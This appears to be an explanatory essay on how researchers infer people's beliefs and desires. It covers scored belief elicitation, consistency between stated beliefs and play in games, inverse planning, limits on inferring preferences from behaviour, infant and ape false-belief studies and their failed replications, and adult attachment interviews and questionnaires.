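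Danz and colleagues tested whether people report their beliefs truthfully. They told students the chance that a randomly selected urn was the red one, for example 80%, and then asked them for that chance, so the right answer was the number they had just read. They told every student that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them the exact chances of winning for each possible answer. Students who saw these details gave false answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true figure wasn't 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and more than half of the false answers from students who saw the details lay between the true figure and 50%.

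The details may have tempted students to hedge. Moving from 80% to 70% lowers a student's chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Red is four times as likely, so the move slightly lowers the overall chance of winning, but it can look like good protection against blue. Answering 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is, and one student called this "my best chance of making the most money". Giving students a calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false answers only to 32.5%.

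A scored report is therefore also an action. The student chooses between bets, and an experimenter who reads the choice as a belief has to assume that the student wants only the best overall chance of winning. A study's conclusions can change when this assumption fails. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they did not give participants the details of the payments, they too found that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain the difference. The gap in confidence disappeared when participants were given the details.

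Experimenters would probably do better to tell people that honest answers pay best and leave out the payment formula. They may not need to pay for answers at all. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed methods of eliciting beliefs and found that the complex ones don't systematically outperform simply asking.

### Whether people act on the beliefs they state

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so it should be easier to check whether a player's actions fit their stated beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-player games with three actions per player. The players also stated which actions they expected their opponents to take.

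Suppose a player has three actions. Top pays her $10 if her opponent chooses Left and nothing otherwise, and Bottom always pays $5. If she says her opponent is 70% likely to choose Left, she should expect $7 from Top. If the third action pays less than $7 on average, Top is the best response to her stated belief, and playing Bottom is inconsistent with that belief.

On average, players failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Choosing at random would produce the best response a third of the time. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) gives the rate of best responses in this study as 52%, or 59% when players stated their beliefs first. Most of the other three-action studies it lists found rates between 63% and 69%. One study found 89%, but its players had only two actions, so choosing at random would have given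 50%.

Players may have wanted something other than money for themselves. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, had 100 students rank the possible pairs of payoffs in each game, including what the opponent would get. The students then stated their beliefs and chose an action with both sets of answers still on the screen. Their choices were best responses 54% of the time when judged by their own earnings and 57% when judged by their rankings. This is a small improvement, though the rankings gave only the order of the students' preferences, not their strength.

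Constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, provide another test of whether generosity explains the mismatch between actions and stated beliefs. As *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* explains, concern for the other player shouldn't affect behaviour in these games as long as people care more about their own payoffs. In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, Rey-Biel found that 67.2% of actions across all games were best responses to stated beliefs. Wolff and Folli give his rate as 69% in constant-sum games and 65% in the others. If generosity were the main cause of the mismatch, the difference should have been much larger.

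Some of the mismatch is probably carelessness. Alempaki and colleagues found that poor choices were common when the options were worth nearly the same, and became rarer as the loss from them grew. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for random errors in a statistical model and still rejected the hypothesis that actions and stated beliefs were consistent. They concluded that people see a game differently when they play it and when they predict what their opponent will do. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions did. An earlier version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* suggests that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs. If so, players may accurately report what they believe when asked, even though a different belief guided their action.

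This can't be the whole explanation either. The students in Alempaki and colleagues' experiment could see their stated beliefs as they chose, yet 43% of their choices were not best responses, even by their own rankings.

Wolff and Folli propose that people often have no single, stable probability to report or act on. In their example, a fan puts their football team's chances at 60% in the heat of a conversation and bets on it. On the way home, the fan remembers that a top scorer is injured and puts the chances at 33%, despite having learned nothing new. In Wolff and Folli's model, a person has a spread of possible probabilities and draws one from it each time they need a belief. The wider the spread, the more often the draw behind a report will differ from the draw behind an action.

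In their main experiment, 55 people each chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected earlier participant had chosen a different one. Only about 68% of choices were best responses. Showing people more of the earlier choices, up to 360, had no overall effect on this rate. Wolff and Folli explain this with a model in which information makes people surer when it agrees with their hunch but less sure when it contradicts it. They developed the model after seeing these results, so the results don't test it. In a follow-up experiment, however, they asked for the same probabilities twice, seven seconds apart, and people often gave different answers, as the model predicts. Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, also found that the large majority of people varied their reports when asked repeatedly about the same game without feedback.

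If Wolff and Folli are right, a mismatch between one report and one action is weak evidence that the person was insincere or confused, because two of their reports might have differed just as much. Asking several times would show how much the answers vary. (Whether beliefs cause choices in the first place is a separate question, which researchers have tested with a trust game.)

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

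Outside the laboratory, observers seldom know an agent's payoffs, yet people readily infer what others think and want from their movements. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) modelled how people might make these inferences in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

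The method is called inverse planning. The observer starts with a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and uses Bayes' rule to run it backwards:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer considers each combination of beliefs and desires, works out how likely the student would be to take his route if he had them, and multiplies that probability by how plausible the combination was beforehand. The full model also includes what the student can see at each point and how this changes his beliefs. Each step takes a little effort, so he wouldn't walk past the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better. By turning back, he shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

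A sequence of actions therefore reveals more than a single choice, but it doesn't fully separate belief from desire. The student might make the same trip because he slightly prefers Mexican food and is almost sure the truck is there, or because he loves Mexican food and thinks there is a small chance the truck is there.

The model allows for imperfect rationality by making the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected value, where a higher β means that the agent chooses the best option more reliably. On the deep pond, if walking round has a value of 0, crossing has an expected value of −4 for someone who is 95% sure the ice will hold and +0.5 for someone who is 99.5% sure. With β at 1, the first person walks round with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.38, so the first is about 2.6 times as likely to take the detour. With β at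 0.1, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.49 and the ratio falls to about 1.2, so Ann's friend can learn less from what she does when she acts less reliably on her beliefs.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animated scenes like the one with the food trucks, and compared their judgements with the model's. Across 73 scenes, the correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlation for beliefs fell to about zero in a version of the model where the agent always knew where the trucks were, and to 0.10 in a version where walking took no effort. However, a simple rule based on which way the agent moved predicted people's judgements of belief about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77, though it did much worse on desires, at 0.62. The evidence that people use inverse planning is therefore stronger for how they judge desires than for how they judge beliefs.

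These correlations measure agreement between the model and human observers, not accuracy, because the "student" was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs to check the inferences against. The researchers also excluded five scenes from the analysis because the agent's behaviour didn't fit their assumption of rationality. Real people sometimes behave this way, and an observer then has to decide whether they wanted something strange or made a mistake.

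### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer can't learn a person's typical errors from behaviour alone, however much of it there is. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer.

They describe an agent as a pair. The reward function is how much the agent values each action in each situation, and the planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all the agent's biases. Suppose that Ann's friend knows exactly what Ann would do in every possible situation. All of these descriptions still fit:

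- Ann wants roughly what other people want and makes ordinary human errors in pursuing it.
- Ann values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- Ann values doing exactly what she does, and never makes an error.
- Ann wants the opposite of what other people want, and her planner works backwards, so that she behaves like someone with ordinary wants.

Watching Ann for longer wouldn't show which description is right, because they all predict the same actions. The usual response is to choose the simplest description that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the goals and the planner. The reversed Ann is about as simple as the ordinary one by this measure, since a programmer only has to put a minus sign in front of the goals and another in front of the planner.

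The two descriptions in the middle of the list are probably simpler than the ordinary one. Given a program for Ann's behaviour, it takes only a little more code to add that she values nothing, or that she values whatever she does. No correct description can be much shorter than this, because each must reproduce her behaviour. But the ordinary description must also specify which of her actions are errors and how large those errors are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

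Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd descriptions are simple, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that the ordinary description is more complex. Even if it is simpler than they think, the reversed Ann shows that we can't use simplicity to identify her goals.

The problem extends to beliefs, because a false belief can lead a planner astray. Ann may walk round the ice because she wants to stay dry and thinks it is thin. Or she may want a soaking and wrongly think she is more likely to get one on the path. Asking her doesn't automatically settle the question. If her words are just more behaviour, a sufficiently perverse Ann who wants a soaking would also say she would hate one. Her friend can use the answer only by assuming that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

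Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises "normative assumptions". They concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't supply them. Baker and colleagues assume that people choose well apart from random slips. This rules out the reversed Ann, but an observer who assumes it will take a repeated mistake for a preference. Researchers can instead model particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimate them along with the person's preferences. They can also start with a model of a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the data.

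Dennett's advice to treat people as rational is also an assumption of this kind. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that people share such assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Ann's friend can safely assume that Ann would rather stay dry. It is harder to know how much Ann minds getting wet, which determined whether the threshold was 0.99 or 0.5.

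## Infants and animals that cannot be asked

Ann's friend can check her interpretation of the detour by asking Ann what she thinks. Researchers who study babies and apes have only behavioural measures, most of which record where the baby or ape looks. Much of this research concerns beliefs about what somebody else believes. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others "theory of mind".

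### The false-belief task

The standard test comes from Wimmer and Perner (1983). The child hears a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the cupboard.

The test works only because Maxi's belief is false. If his mother had left the chocolate where he put it, a child with no idea that people have beliefs could answer correctly by saying where the chocolate was. Because she moves it, that child says "the drawer". A correct answer may still be a lucky guess. If a child who understands belief always says "the cupboard", and a child who guesses says it half the time, one correct answer favors understanding over guessing by a likelihood ratio of only 2.

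Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the drawer, but children usually start to answer correctly at about four. Rakoczy, in a handbook chapter on implicit theory of mind, notes that children tend to master several different-looking tests of this understanding at the same time. This suggests that their understanding changes, not just their ability to follow one sort of story.

In *Implicit understanding of belief* (1994), Clements and Perner recorded children's eye movements as well as their answers. The experimenter wondered aloud where the character would look for the object before asking the children. Many children of about three looked at the place where the character had left the object, but then named the other place. The same child's gaze and answer therefore suggested different beliefs about what the character would do.

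### Fifteen-month-olds and the watermelon

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used a test without language. They tested 56 infants averaging 15 months and 7 days old. Each infant watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box, which stood opposite a yellow one, and then reach into the green box on two further trials. The toy then either stayed in the green box or moved, sometimes while a closed opening blocked the woman's view. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and paused, and the researchers timed how long the infant kept looking. They assumed that infants look longer at events that violate their expectations.

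| What happened to the toy | Where it was | Where the woman last saw it | Infants looked longer when she reached into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the green box while she watched | Green | Green | Yellow |
| Moved to the yellow box while she watched | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Moved to the yellow box out of her sight | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| Moved to the yellow box while she watched, then back out of her sight | Green | Yellow | Green |

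In all four conditions, infants looked longer when the woman searched somewhere other than where she should have believed the toy was. The bottom two rows show that they didn't simply expect her to go to the toy. The differences were statistically reliable in every condition, but each condition had only 14 infants, seven for each box. The researchers excluded another 14 infants, including four who had looked unusually long.

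### Why looks and answers might differ

One explanation is that infants already understand false beliefs but the spoken task hides it. To answer the question about Maxi, a child has to follow a story, understand the question, choose a response and perhaps resist the urge to name the chocolate's real location. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) contrast tasks like this with "spontaneous-response" tasks, where researchers only watch what the child does. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, notes that such studies seem to show that infants as young as six months understand false beliefs.

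Apperly and Butterfill (2009) proposed that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* explains that, on this account, infants "register" another person's belief without fully representing it. A baby might record that a woman encountered a toy at a green box, and expect her to go back there. The full ability develops later and also covers what a person takes an object to be, as when someone mistakes one object for another.

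The two accounts therefore differ most clearly over mistakes about identity. In 2009, Scott and Baillargeon reported that 18-month-olds could attribute a false belief about which of two toy penguins was which. But in 2013, Low and Watts reported a "blind spot" for such mistakes in people's rapid tracking of beliefs, as the two-systems account predicts.

Infants may also be responding to something simpler. In a 2005 reply to the watermelon study, Perner and Ruffman suggested that infants had seen the woman, the toy and a particular box together, and looked longer when she went to the other box because the combination was new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 published and unpublished studies and found that both kinds of novelty affect infants' looking. Infants' looks can therefore reflect more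 than a change in what is on view, but a researcher has to rule out such a change before treating a longer look as evidence about beliefs.

### Failed replications

Many laboratories have since tried and failed to repeat the early findings. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes a review by Kulke and Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished studies. Replications that failed or only partly worked outnumbered successful ones, whichever method researchers used. In one of the failures, two laboratories tried to repeat Southgate, Senju and Csibra's influential 2007 study of two-year-olds, with some of the original researchers taking part.

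The 2007 study measured anticipatory looking, or looking at a place before someone acts there. Children watched a puppet put a ball in one box and then move it to another. A person saw the move in one version but had turned away in the other. In both versions, the puppet then took the ball away while the person wasn't looking. A child who just looked where the ball had last been would choose the correct box, where the person would expect the ball, only if the person had seen the move.

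*Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* summarises several attempts by Kulke and colleagues to repeat the experiment. In one, all age groups passed the version that the shortcut solves, but only young adults passed the other version. A second attempt succeeded only with the version that the shortcut solves. These results favour an explanation based on simpler cues over one based on an early understanding of belief. They also weaken the two-systems account, because a child who registers where the person last saw the ball should pass both versions.

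Positive results still appear. *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children* reports that 34 neurotypical children looked at the correct place more than chance when a person had a false belief. But they didn't reliably do so when the belief was true, which should have been easier.

### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies, an international consortium of infant laboratories, studied the problem with a much larger sample and with researchers from both sides, including Baillargeon. It began with a simpler distinction, between someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

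Participants watch animations of a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box by one of its two exits. The bear follows, and while it is out of sight in the tunnel, an eye-tracker records which exit the participant watches. After four of these trials, the mouse hides in one box and then switches to the other. The bear either sees the switch or stands outside with its back turned and does not see the mouse enter either box.

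If viewers take account of what the bear knows, they should look more at the exit by the mouse when the bear saw the mouse hide. The adults did this. The estimates in the full paper, which Zimmer reprints, imply that they spent about 58% of their looking time at the two exits on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it didn't. The toddlers looked at the mouse's exit less when the bear knew (about 56%) than when it didn't (about 66%). They could predict where the bear would go in the simpler trials, so the method picked up their expectations about goals.

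Schuwerk and colleagues offer several explanations but haven't yet tested them. Toddlers glanced between the mouse and the bear less than adults did as the mouse switched boxes, so they may have missed what the bear saw. Or they may have understood that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a sign so that the game could continue. If the second explanation is right, the same look means different things in adults and toddlers.

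The result weakens the case for using anticipatory looks as evidence that toddlers understand belief. It is also a problem for the two-systems account, because the simple system is supposed to track who has seen what. A tendency to look wherever the mouse is would explain part of the pattern, but not why toddlers looked there less when the bear knew where it was. The project doesn't directly test the watermelon result, since Onishi and Baillargeon measured infants' reactions after the woman had reached, and reacting may be easier than predicting.

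More data alone won't tell researchers what an infant's longer look means. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that it could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that current tasks rarely distinguish between these. They suggest combining looking times with brain and pupil measurements.

### Apes and the behaviour-rule objection

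For many years, apes also seemed to fail false-belief tests. Krupenye and colleagues (2016) then showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person in an ape suit hid from a man in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the person in the suit left. When the man returned, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he should have believed the person was hiding. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, points out that this method was developed for infants who can't yet talk. The doubts about anticipatory looking in toddlers therefore apply to the apes too, although *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* provides evidence from helping instead of looking.

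The psychologist Daniel Povinelli raised an objection that would apply even if all these results replicated. An ape can't see a belief, so it has to infer one from something observable, such as which way a person was facing when someone moved an object. But an ape that can infer a belief from that observation, and then predict behavior from the belief, could also learn to predict the behavior directly from the observation. For example, chimpanzees go for food that a dominant chimpanzee can't see. They may understand what the dominant sees, or they may have learned to avoid food when nothing stands between it and a dominant.

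The watermelon study has the same problem. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" predicts the right box in every row of the table. Onishi and Baillargeon reply that infants can also predict where a person will search when that person has to infer a toy's location from other clues, and that one idea of belief is simpler than a long list of rules. Suppose there are five ways to learn where a toy is and four ways to act on that information. An observer who links each clue directly to each action needs 20 rules, whereas one who infers a belief needs nine links, five to the belief and four from it. This is a good reason to prefer the belief explanation if infants cope with many combinations, but a weaker one when an experiment tests only one or two.

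Showing that an ape interprets the same movement in different ways doesn't settle the matter either. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person stood up and turned towards a bucket of food. Chimpanzees usually rushed to the bucket, but they stayed put longer if a call had just come over a walkie-talkie in the same direction. They may have inferred that the person was going to answer the call, or they may have learned that people go towards things that make noise.

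To separate the two explanations, Povinelli and others proposed an experiment with goggles. An ape tries on two pairs that look the same from the outside except for their colour, and finds that it can see through one but not the other. It then meets people wearing each pair. The ape has never watched anyone act in these goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about how people wearing each colour behave. If it treats only the wearer of the opaque pair as unable to see, it must be drawing on its own experience of wearing them.

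Senju and colleagues (2011) had some 18-month-olds try on an opaque blindfold and others try on a trick one that looked the same but that they could see through. The infants then watched a puppet remove a toy while a person wore a blindfold. Only the infants who had worn the opaque one looked as if they expected the person to search where the toy had been. Kano and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in apes, using a barrier that some had experienced as opaque and others as see-through.

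These results count against rules based only on a person's outward appearance. But an infant could learn from wearing the blindfold that it blocks the view, then apply the old rule that people return to where they last saw something. The experiment is therefore better evidence that infants understand seeing than that they understand belief. Both studies also measured anticipatory looks.

### Whose belief the task measures

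A child who fails the false-belief task by saying that Maxi will look in the drawer still has beliefs, including a correct one about where the chocolate is. The answer casts doubt on whether the child also has a belief about what Maxi believes. The task tests for that second belief, so failing it doesn't show that a three-year-old, or an ape, lacks beliefs about the world.

A look can also reveal the wrong one of the two. A toddler who watches the mouse's exit may be predicting where the bear will go, or may simply be thinking about the mouse. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) tried to measure infants' own expectations about where a hidden object would reappear, by recording how much their pupils widened. In trials where another person had a false belief about the object, 18-month-olds seemed surprised when it came out of the place that was really empty.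 Nine-month-olds showed the opposite pattern, as if they remembered the object where the other person wrongly thought it was. (In the older group, the difference lasted less than a second and disappeared when the researchers averaged over the full five seconds.)

An infant who misremembered the toy's location in this way could pass the watermelon test without any idea of what the woman believed, just by expecting her to reach where the infant remembered the toy. Onishi and Baillargeon's infants were 15 months old, between the two ages in the pupil study, so it isn't clear whether they would still have made this error.

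## Interviews, questionnaires and observation in attachment research

Psychologists have also tried to find out what infants expect of their parents. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed attachment theory to explain a child's tie to its parents, thought that children build an "internal working model", a representation of a close relationship. A one-year-old's model might include the expectation that her mother will come when she cries, and the feelings that go with it. The model therefore contains something like beliefs, though the child has never put them into words. Adults have working models too, and researchers infer them from interviews and questionnaires.

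Main, Kaplan and Cassidy (1985), in *Security in Infancy, Childhood, and Adulthood*, define a working model as a set of conscious or unconscious rules for organising information about attachment and for allowing or limiting access to it. Under this definition, two adults with equally unhappy childhoods can have different working models if one can think about those years easily and the other can't.

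Main and colleagues argue that a working model can change even when the other person is absent. Their example is Thomas, a two-year-old who stayed with the researchers James and Joyce Robertson during ten days away from his mother. Joyce Robertson repeatedly showed him a photograph of himself with his mother. At first he kissed it, a few days later he stood back and looked down, and towards the end he turned his back on it. The photograph was the same and his mother hadn't been there to treat him differently, so something in Thomas must have changed. It may have been his model of the relationship, or he may just have learned that the picture upset him.

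### The Strange Situation

The standard procedure for observing attachment in infants is Mary Ainsworth's Strange Situation. A parent and infant enter an unfamiliar playroom with toys and a stranger. The parent leaves and returns twice, and coders pay particular attention to what the infant does at each reunion. Secure infants go to the parent, accept comfort and soon return to play. Avoidant infants turn away from the parent and towards the toys. Resistant infants seek contact but fight it, and stay upset. A later category, disorganised, covers behaviour such as freezing or approaching the parent with the head turned away.

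Coders concentrate on reunions because an infant playing with her mother may just be responding to her mother's last move. Her behavior when her mother returns should depend more on what she expects from her mother.

Avoidant infants keep exploring while the parent is away, as if they hadn't noticed, but coders can't infer from this that they are calm. Van IJzendoorn (1995), in *Adult Attachment Representations, Parental Responsiveness, and Infant Attachment*, describes a study in which their heart rates rose as much as those of secure infants during the separation, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol tended to rise more.

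An infant's attachment classification seems to reflect its history with a particular parent. If the classifications reflected temperament, such as how placid a baby is, an infant should behave similarly with both parents. But in the sample that Main and colleagues studied, the correlation between an infant's security with the mother and with the father was zero. Ainsworth also watched her first group of families at home for a year, and the mothers of secure infants responded much more sensitively to their babies' signals.

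It is harder to show that the infant represents that history. A baby whose mother has often pushed her away might expect rejection, or might only have formed a habit of turning to her toys. Povinelli's objection to the ape studies applies here too.

### The Adult Attachment Interview

Main and colleagues decided that they couldn't ask adults directly about their working models, because people might describe relationships in stereotypes that had little to do with the model guiding them. They instead used an hour-long interview, which George, Kaplan and Main (1985) set out in *Adult Attachment Interview Protocol*. The interviewer asks for five adjectives that describe the person's childhood relationship with each parent, then asks why they chose each one. Later questions cover what the person did when upset or hurt, whether they ever felt rejected, and why they think their parents behaved as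 they did.

Coders then read a word-for-word transcript. They mainly judge whether the account is coherent, using four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker should be truthful and have evidence for what they say, be brief but complete, stay relevant, and be clear and orderly.

Van IJzendoorn quotes an example from the coding manual. Asked about their mother, a speaker says, "She was loving." Later the same speaker recalls going outside when hurt, "because I knew she would get angry with me". The memory contradicts the adjective, and the speaker doesn't seem to notice. The coder judges this inconsistency and doesn't try to work out whether the mother was in fact loving. The inconsistency breaks the first maxim, since the speaker has praised the mother without evidence, and it counts towards a classification of "dismissing". Main and colleagues describe a similar case, in which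 a father called his relationship with his mother "fine" but remembered being afraid to tell her that he had broken his hand.

Someone with the same childhood could be classified as secure. They might say that their mother was often angry, that they used to hide their injuries from her, and that they now think she was overworked. Raters judged one father secure even though he had a history of rejection, abuse and loss. When the interviewer asked if he had ever felt rejected as a child, he laughed and said, "If that ain't rejection, I don't know what the hell is!"

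Each interview classification has a counterpart among infants:

| Parent's classification | Typical way of talking about childhood | Classification expected for the infant |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, or autonomous | Clear and consistent, whether the memories are good or bad | Secure |
| Dismissing | High praise that the memories don't support, or insistence on not remembering | Avoidant |
| Preoccupied | Angry, confused or rambling, often losing track of the question | Resistant |
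| Unresolved | Brief lapses in reasoning or speech when discussing a death or abuse | Disorganised |

The interview transcript is a verbal report, but coders also treat it as behaviour, because much of the score depends on how the person talks. This makes the result harder for the speaker to control. For example, a dismissing speaker who wants to present their childhood as happy may still describe a memory that contradicts this.

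Most of the checks that van IJzendoorn reviews suggest that coherence is not just a sign of verbal skill. One team also interviewed people about their jobs, using the same format and similar scoring, and found that how coherently people talked about work was unrelated to how coherently they talked about childhood. The same team found that secure speakers did better on a test of mental ability, but five other studies found no link with IQ. Dismissing speakers, who often say that they can't remember their early relationships, had no general difficulty remembering other childhood events.

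The adult attachment interview takes a lot of work. Bakermans-Kranenburg, Dagan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Celebrating more than 26,000 adult attachment interviews* that the interviews reported so far represent 170 years of one person's work. If a working year is 1,700 hours, that is about 11 hours per interview. The method also relies heavily on the coders, who learn the scoring system on a training course. In a German study by Petrowski, Imhoff and colleagues (2025), *Testing convergence among attachment methods*, certified coders agreed on which of the four classifications to give for only 59% of the interviews that were coded twice.

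### Questionnaires about closeness

Social psychologists developed a much cheaper method, which is to ask people directly in a questionnaire. In the 1980s, Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver noticed that adults in love resembled Ainsworth's infants. Some were comfortable relying on a partner, some kept their distance, and some were clingy and afraid of losing the other person. They and others wrote questionnaires about these feelings.

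In *The adult attachment interview and self-reports of romantic attachment*, Shaver, Belsky and Brennan (2000) used a questionnaire with 18 statements, such as "I am comfortable depending on others". People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings produce three scores, for comfort with closeness, willingness to depend on others, and anxiety about being abandoned or unloved. Agreeing with "I find it difficult to allow myself to depend on others" lowers the second score.

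Researchers who use questionnaires take people at their word. Someone who agrees that they are comfortable depending on others gets a high score even if they can't remember ever doing so, whereas an interviewer would ask for an example. People probably know whether they are worried about a partner today, but summing up years of relationships in a number is harder, and some people may answer from their general idea of themselves instead.

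Many of these questionnaires are about romantic partners, while the interview is mostly about parents. *Ghosts from the Nursery* uses a newer questionnaire with nine items, such as "It helps to turn to this person in times of need", that people can answer separately about their mother, father or partner.

### How well the measures agree

Van IJzendoorn combined studies that had interviewed parents and observed their infants in the Strange Situation. He could directly compare the two classifications for 661 parent-infant pairs. In 75% of pairs, parent and infant were both classified as secure or both as insecure.

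Some of those matches would occur by chance. If 57% of parents and 57% of infants were secure, and parents had been paired with infants at random, about 51% of the pairs would still match. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With the same illustrative percentages, 78% of secure infants would have a secure parent, compared with 29% of insecure infants. A secure interview would therefore be about 2.7 times as likely if the infant is secure than if the infant is insecure, a ratio known as the likelihood ratio. This is useful for prediction, but many individual predictions would still be wrong.

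The interview and the questionnaires agree only weakly about the same person. Roisman and colleagues (2007), in *The Adult Attachment Interview and self-reports of attachment style*, combined studies with a total of 961 people and found an average correlation of 0.09 between security in the interview and self-reported attachment style. If half of the people counted as secure on each measure, the two measures would agree on 54 or 55 people in every 100, compared with 50 by chance. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from someone's questionnaire score about how they would do in the interview.

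Across the 18 samples that van IJzendoorn combined, the link between the parent's interview and the infant's security was equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.47. A parent's interview therefore predicts how her baby will behave when she returns to the room far better than it predicts how she will describe herself on a questionnaire.

### Scoring rules and known answers

The way researchers developed the interview might seem to explain why its results match infants' attachment. According to van IJzendoorn, they designed it to distinguish between parents whose infants had already been classified in the Strange Situation. Main and colleagues interviewed the parents about five years after observing the infants. Ruth Goldwyn devised a scoring system for the transcripts, and the scores correlated with the infants' earlier security at 0.62 for mothers and 0.37 for fathers.

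The raters didn't know how the infants had been classified, so knowing that a baby was avoidant couldn't lead them to score its mother as incoherent. But blind scoring can't correct for bias in the scoring rules. If anyone decided what should count as incoherent by comparing the transcripts with the infants' classifications, the rules would partly describe those families.

Suppose a researcher has transcripts from 32 mothers and checks them for 100 features of speech that are unrelated to each other and to how infants behave. By chance, the best of the 100 would typically correlate with the infants' security at about 0.47. A scoring rule based on that feature would seem to predict security well in these families, but it would fail in 32 new ones.

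Main and colleagues don't report how much the known classifications shaped the scoring rules, so it is unclear how much of the first result came from fitting the rules to the infants' behaviour. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat those interviews and observations as fully separate evidence, because that would count the infants' behaviour twice to the extent that the rules were fitted to it.

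Later samples are much better evidence. In the studies that van IJzendoorn included, interview coders didn't know the infants' classifications, and infant coders didn't know the parents'. Some researchers interviewed parents before the baby was born. A rule that only described the first families would have failed in almost all of these samples. The pooled correlation of about 0.47 is close to the average of the first two results, which suggests that any fitting didn't inflate those early results greatly, though the comparison is rough with only about 30 parents of each sex.

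Blind coding makes the agreement real, but it doesn't show what the interview measures. Researchers designed the scoring to pick up whatever distinguishes the parents of secure infants from the parents of insecure ones. That might be a working model of attachment, or it might be something else about these parents that affects both how they talk and how their babies behave. The two measures also concern different people. When a dismissing mother has an avoidant baby, researchers haven't measured one state twice. They have found a link between a state of hers and a state of her baby's, and either measure could be in error about its own. (Some critics also object that it is circular to explain behaviour by a working model that was inferred from it.)

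### One construct or two

The correlation of 0.09 has two main explanations. The interview and the questionnaires may be meant to measure the same construct, with at least one of them failing to do so. Or they may measure two different constructs reasonably well, both of which researchers call attachment security.

Random error can't explain the gap by itself. If two measures reflect exactly the same construct, and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them should be about

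√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. The coders in Petrowski and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.43, which is a rough and rather pessimistic stand-in for the interview's reliability. A typical questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.8. Two such measures of a single construct should correlate at around 0.59, more than six times the average that Roisman and colleagues found.

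Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues argue that the distortion is systematic. Dismissing people tend to describe their histories and relationships too favourably, while preoccupied people may exaggerate their troubles. If so, the state that a questionnaire is meant to detect also affects how people answer it. Suppose that 80% of secure people and 70% of dismissing people agree that they are comfortable depending on others. Agreement then favours "secure" over "dismissing" by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, even if everyone answers sincerely.

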